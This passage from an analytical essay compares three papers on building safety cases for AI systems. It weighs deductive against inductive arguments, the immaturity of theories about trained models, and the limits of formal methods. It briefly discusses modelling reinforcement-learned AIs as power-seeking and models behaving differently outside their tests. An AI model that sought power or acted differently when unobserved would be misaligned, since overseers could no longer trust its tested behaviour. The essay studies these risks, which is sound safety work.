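RobotCorp is in the third row of the table and superintelligence is in the fourth. Further down the table, the evidence is less about the system and more about the theories and idealisations people use to reason about it.

The method is harder to apply in the fourth row. Nobody has experience with the future system or can describe it and its surroundings in detail, so a decision-maker has less reason to trust the experts. Barrett and colleagues suspect that nobody could dismiss all the serious defeaters, which would probably make it impossible to assess residual doubt. They produced only a sketch, but still found the method useful for making assumptions explicit.

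They also seem less strict about idealisations here. They accept that people should model AIs trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) as seeking power, arguing that rewarding success leads a system to learn power-seeking as a means to its goals. That may be right, but it is no better supported than some of the idealisations they rejected for the coding agent.

### Whether theories of trained models are mature enough

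The document-evaluation system belongs in the second row, because it exists but nobody can test it on every possible document. Barrett and colleagues write that arguments in this situation rely partly on "mature theories of extrapolation". Statistics provides such a theory for documents like those in a random sample. The idealisations about stealth and awareness were meant to provide one for a model's behaviour outside its tests, but they failed because they lacked evidence.

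Mathematical proof is unlikely to fill the gap soon. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose neural networks, since engineers have long doubted that these methods are practical even for simpler software. They find that the vast majority of analyses in AI safety cases are qualitative, and that none of the work they list had been formally peer-reviewed.

Feakins and colleagues also want evidence about a model's development, which might help. If developers had filtered all information about weapons out of the training data, that would be a more useful premise than a set of test questions the model failed. But Feakins and colleagues concede that the amount of training data makes complete removal impossible, and a model might still work out some of what was missing.

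Deductive steps are therefore feasible today for the software around a model and for error rates on a defined population of documents. The theories are not mature enough to justify deductive steps for most claims that a model can't or won't do something. An author can still write the side-claim for such a step but can't support it, so the case stays unfinished.

### Different words and different conclusions

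Some of the disagreement among the three papers is only about terminology. Lee and colleagues use "deductive" for arguments from rules and design, while Barrett and colleagues use it for steps that guarantee their conclusions. Both accept statistics, explanations of past failures and comparisons with similar systems as support for a claim. A "pass condition" would also serve the same purpose as a side-claim if the author had to write it into the case and support it with evidence.

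The two teams disagree in substance about whether a finished case may contain a step whose subclaims could all be true while its conclusion is false. Lee and colleagues recommend adopting the AI reviewer because its scores are consistent, but they give no premise connecting consistency with fairness. Barrett and colleagues leave their case open and recommend no deployment. The stakes explain part of the difference, since a robot is more likely to kill someone than a badly scored bid is. But the missing premise still matters to the losing bidders, even if the stakes are low for everyone else.

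Feakins and colleagues take no position on deductive steps. In their example, they argue that an AI system will not have a catastrophic impact because its developers have controlled two hazards. They describe these as two of many, so the step is inductive as it stands.

Lee and colleagues describe a shift from justifying a design to justifying behaviour, because developers discover so much about a model only by testing it. Feakins and colleagues mainly object to arguments that infer safety from behaviour in tests, and they insist on evidence about the design as well. The document-evaluation system needs both kinds. Engineers can find out how often it misjudges an application only by testing it. But if separate software removes every applicant's name before the model receives the document, they can deduce that the model doesn't use the names, which no number of tests would establish as firmly.
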